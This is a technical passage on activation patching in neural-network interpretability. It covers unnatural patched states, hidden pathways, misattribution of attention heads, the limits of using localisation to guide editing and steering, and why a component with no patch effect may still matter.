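A patched run combines values from two runs, possibly in a way that no prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two neurons whose natural values fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle, but taking the first neuron's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle.

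Attention patching can also push a head's output well outside the range of either run, and later layers then have to process that output. In the earlier example with two positions, the output was 3.6 in the target run and 2.6 in the source run. Combining the source run's weights with the target run's values gave 0.8, and the reverse combination gave 1.2.

Setting a value to zero can move it even further from its normal range. Ahmad and colleagues add that when researchers replace values with zeros or averages, they don't choose how large the change is relative to the difference between two matched prompts, and this relative size is different for every pair.

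An unnatural state is harmless if its unusual features don't affect later layers, but it is a problem when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which activating such a pathway produces the expected answer for the wrong reason. The network predicts class A if its score is above zero. One of the three units that feed the score computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative.

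| State | h | Output of this unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The patch adds the average difference between the A and B states, which changes the model's answer to A. However, the whole measured effect comes from a unit that no natural A state activates.

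### How often unnatural states matter

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) looked for this problem in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They patched the residual stream on tasks such as subject–verb agreement, then repeated each successful patch while keeping later MLP neurons within their range in natural runs with the same answer. If this restriction reduced the logit difference by more than a typical run's entire logit difference, they concluded that the patch had relied on out-of-range activity.

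None of the successful patches that copied a whole state did so. For the other standard methods tested, the share was at most 0.8 per cent.

Liu and Chen checked the test by planting hidden pathways in the same models. The test detected 80 to 94 per cent of the successes that depended on pathways with out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6 per cent when each neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unnatural. It also covered only MLP neurons at the last position, so the low rates do not measure how often a mixture of attention weights and values misleads.

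Learned patches are riskier than copying a whole state. To learn one, a researcher searches for a single direction in the state that gives the expected answer when patched. Because the search optimises for that answer, it uses whichever pathway produces it most easily. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100 per cent of the successes from such searches went through the planted pathways when those pathways involved out-of-range neurons.

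*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) derives a related problem for attention. Let a be the direction that determines how a head's attention score at a position responds to the state there, and let Δ be the difference between the source and target states. Copying the whole state changes the score by a · Δ. Copying only the part along a direction d of length 1 changes it by (a · d)(d · Δ), which can be as large as:

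½ (a · Δ + |a| |Δ|)

If a and Δ are at right angles and both have length 4, copying the whole state leaves the score unchanged, but copying along the best direction raises it by 8. For a head that reads two positions, this could raise one position's attention weight from 0.002 to 0.88. The learned patch would then seem to reveal a strong influence on attention, even though the full difference between the prompts has no such influence. Freezing the attention weights shows how much of the patch effect depends on the change in those weights.

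Two other experiments combined attention weights from one run with values from another. In *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026), one prompt contained supportive information and the other contained conflicting information. Copying only the values from the supportive run reproduced most of the effect of copying both weights and values, while copying only the weights reproduced much less of it.

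*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) reports the opposite balance in Ouro, a language model that passes text through the same layers several times. Ouro answered none of 256 questions correctly without steering, and steering its internal states raised this to 251. Copying only the attention patterns from the steered run into the unsteered run gave 248 correct answers. Copying only the values gave no correct answers, and neither did copying attention patterns from an unrelated problem.

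Controls like these are good evidence against the worry about mixed states. A patch that only disrupted the model would be very unlikely to produce nearly all the right answers, and if any unusual attention pattern could produce them, the unrelated patterns should have worked too. The result was less complete in another looped model, where the steered patterns raised accuracy from 39.2 to 61.6 per cent.

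Measuring how far a patched value is from natural ones is less useful. On the "he" or "she" task, the distance to the nearest natural state was worse than chance at identifying successes that relied on planted pathways. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, flags a patched value if its Mahalanobis distance from the average exceeds 2. This distance adjusts for how much values normally vary in each direction, but it grows with the number of dimensions. For normally distributed values with 64 dimensions, a typical natural value is about 8 from the average, so the rule as written would flag almost everything.

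The library then labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in the output. Patching any important component would meet that condition, whether or not the patch activated a hidden pathway.

### When an earlier head gets the credit

Even without compensation or unnatural states, a patch can identify the wrong head. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, describe a case in which this could happen. They gave language models several worked examples with a hidden operator, such as "8 ? 6 = 14", and asked for the answer to a new sum. One of the examples used a different operator. In 81 per cent of the cases where this example turned a right answer from Qwen3-4B into a wrong one, the model had applied that example's operator.

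Their evidence suggests that the model represents both operators in its early and middle layers and selects one in the late layers. They wanted to find the late heads that resolve this conflict badly, and argue that patching would give false positives. If a researcher restores the clean output of an earlier head that registers the conflict, later heads no longer have a conflict to resolve. The answer recovers, so the earlier head wrongly appears to be the one that resolves the conflict.

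Jiao and colleagues argue this but do not test it by patching. An example with invented numbers shows how it could affect a ranking. In the example, the logit difference is the right operator's logit minus the odd operator's.

| Run (invented numbers) | Logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| Corrupted | −1.0 | 0.00 |
| Clean output for the head that registers the conflict | 2.8 | 0.95 |
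| Clean output for the head that resolves it | 2.2 | 0.80 |
| Clean output for the first head, with the second held at its corrupted output | −0.6 | 0.10 |

The head that registers the conflict ranks first, but the last row shows that almost all of its effect passes through the other head. Gandikota and colleagues used the same kind of test in their picture task, restoring the relay heads' original values.

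This reply shows the order of the heads but not what each one does. The later head might only pass on a result that another component computed. To test whether it resolves conflicts, a researcher could give it inputs from prompts with one, two or three odd examples and check whether its output follows the majority.

Jiao and colleagues instead looked for heads whose direct support for the right operator fell most when the odd example was present. This avoids counting an earlier head's effect on later ones, but it could miss heads that affect the answer indirectly, as the S-inhibition heads do in the two-name task.

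### Where to edit or steer

Researchers often locate a component because they want to change the model's behaviour. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to argue that certain MLP layers recall facts, and then edited weights in those layers to change the facts the model recalled. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) by comparing how large an effect causal tracing measured at each layer with how well edits to that layer worked. The tracing results gave almost no guidance on which layer to edit, and edits could succeed in layers where tracing had found little effect.

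Causal tracing shows where restoring information recovers the answer, but an edit only needs to write a new answer where later layers will use it, and it can override what other layers have contributed. An edit that works at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact there.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tests two patching-based steering methods on 36 models from 14 families. Both methods try to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector. In one method, the vector is called a function vector. To make it, a researcher averages each attention head's output over prompts for a task, such as giving a word's opposite. The researcher then patches these averages into prompts with random, uninformative examples to find the heads that best restore the right answer, and sums those heads' averages. Adding this sum to the residual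 stream should make the model perform the task without examples.

A task vector is the whole hidden state at one layer when the model runs on a prompt with examples. It replaces the state at that layer when the model runs on a prompt without examples.

The original studies had used only a few models. Da Silva and colleagues tested 11 tasks, searching over layers, and found that performance varied widely. For function vectors, they also varied the strength of the vector and the number of heads, from 2 to 1,024. Even after this tuning, several model families showed no improvement or got worse. Task vectors do not use a ranking of heads, so their failures are not evidence against ranking heads.

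*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* compared attention heads with the same index across layers on a simple multiplication task. For one index, removing the head did the most damage in the first layer, but restoring its clean output helped most in the seventh. Steering directions computed from some samples barely improved predictions on others. The researchers suggest that this model represents a task through attention to its examples and so has no fixed direction to steer.

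There is also evidence that locating heads can help. Stöhr and colleagues improved answers about pictures by steering heads they had ranked by patching, and steering random heads did not give the same gains. In one small looped model, copying the steered attention pattern of a single head raised accuracy from 68.3 to 89.4 per cent, close to the 93.8 per cent from copying all four heads' patterns.

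Jiao and colleagues also got better results by disabling some of the heads they had identified, though they had found them with scores other than patching. The table gives the relative change in accuracy on the operator task when they disabled eight heads. The early heads attend strongly to particular examples and change their output most when those examples are wrong. The late heads lose the most support for the right operator.

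| Model | Early heads | Late heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +4.9% | +8.4% | −2.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.9% | +1.9% | −2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +11.1% | +4.3% | −2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.6% | +2.0% | −2.6% |

The identified heads did better than random ones in every model, but the gains in Qwen3-4B were small. In Llama-3.2-3B, disabling only five of the early heads had no effect. Localisation can therefore suggest where to intervene, but researchers still need to try the same intervention at other sites to know whether the suggested one is best.

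### Why a component with no effect may still matter

A component can matter even when its patch effect is near zero. The table lists reasons why this can happen and how to test for them.

| Reason for the missing effect | What can reveal the role |
|---|---|
| The component has the same value on both prompts | A second prompt that changes what it tracks |
| Noising leaves a duplicate intact | Denoising, or noising both |
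| Denoising leaves a necessary partner corrupted | Noising, or restoring both |
| Later components compensate | Holding them at their original values |
| Direct and indirect effects cancel | Measuring each route separately |
| Effects cancel across prompts | Averaging their absolute sizes |
| The study counts only changed answers | A continuous measure, such as logit difference |
| The component is a dormant backup | Removing the main component first |

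Measured effects are hardest to interpret when a model has dormant backups. Suppose a main head contributes 1 to the logit difference, a backup head contributes 1 only when the main head is missing, and a third head never contributes.

| Contribution (invented numbers) | Intact model | Main head removed |
|---|---|---|
| Main head | 1 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 1 |
| Idle head | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

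In the intact model, the backup head and the idle head both output zero, so removing either changes nothing. If they write in the same direction, the gradients at their outputs are also the same. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on these measurements can distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Once the main head is removed, removing the backup lowers the total from 1 to 0, while removing the idle head still has no effect.

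A patch can also have no effect in one context and a large effect in another. Grant and colleagues extend their small network with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. With the patched state, the network answers A when this number is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the patch, it answers C only when the number is at least 1. A researcher who tested only contexts below 0.75 would not see the patch produce C.
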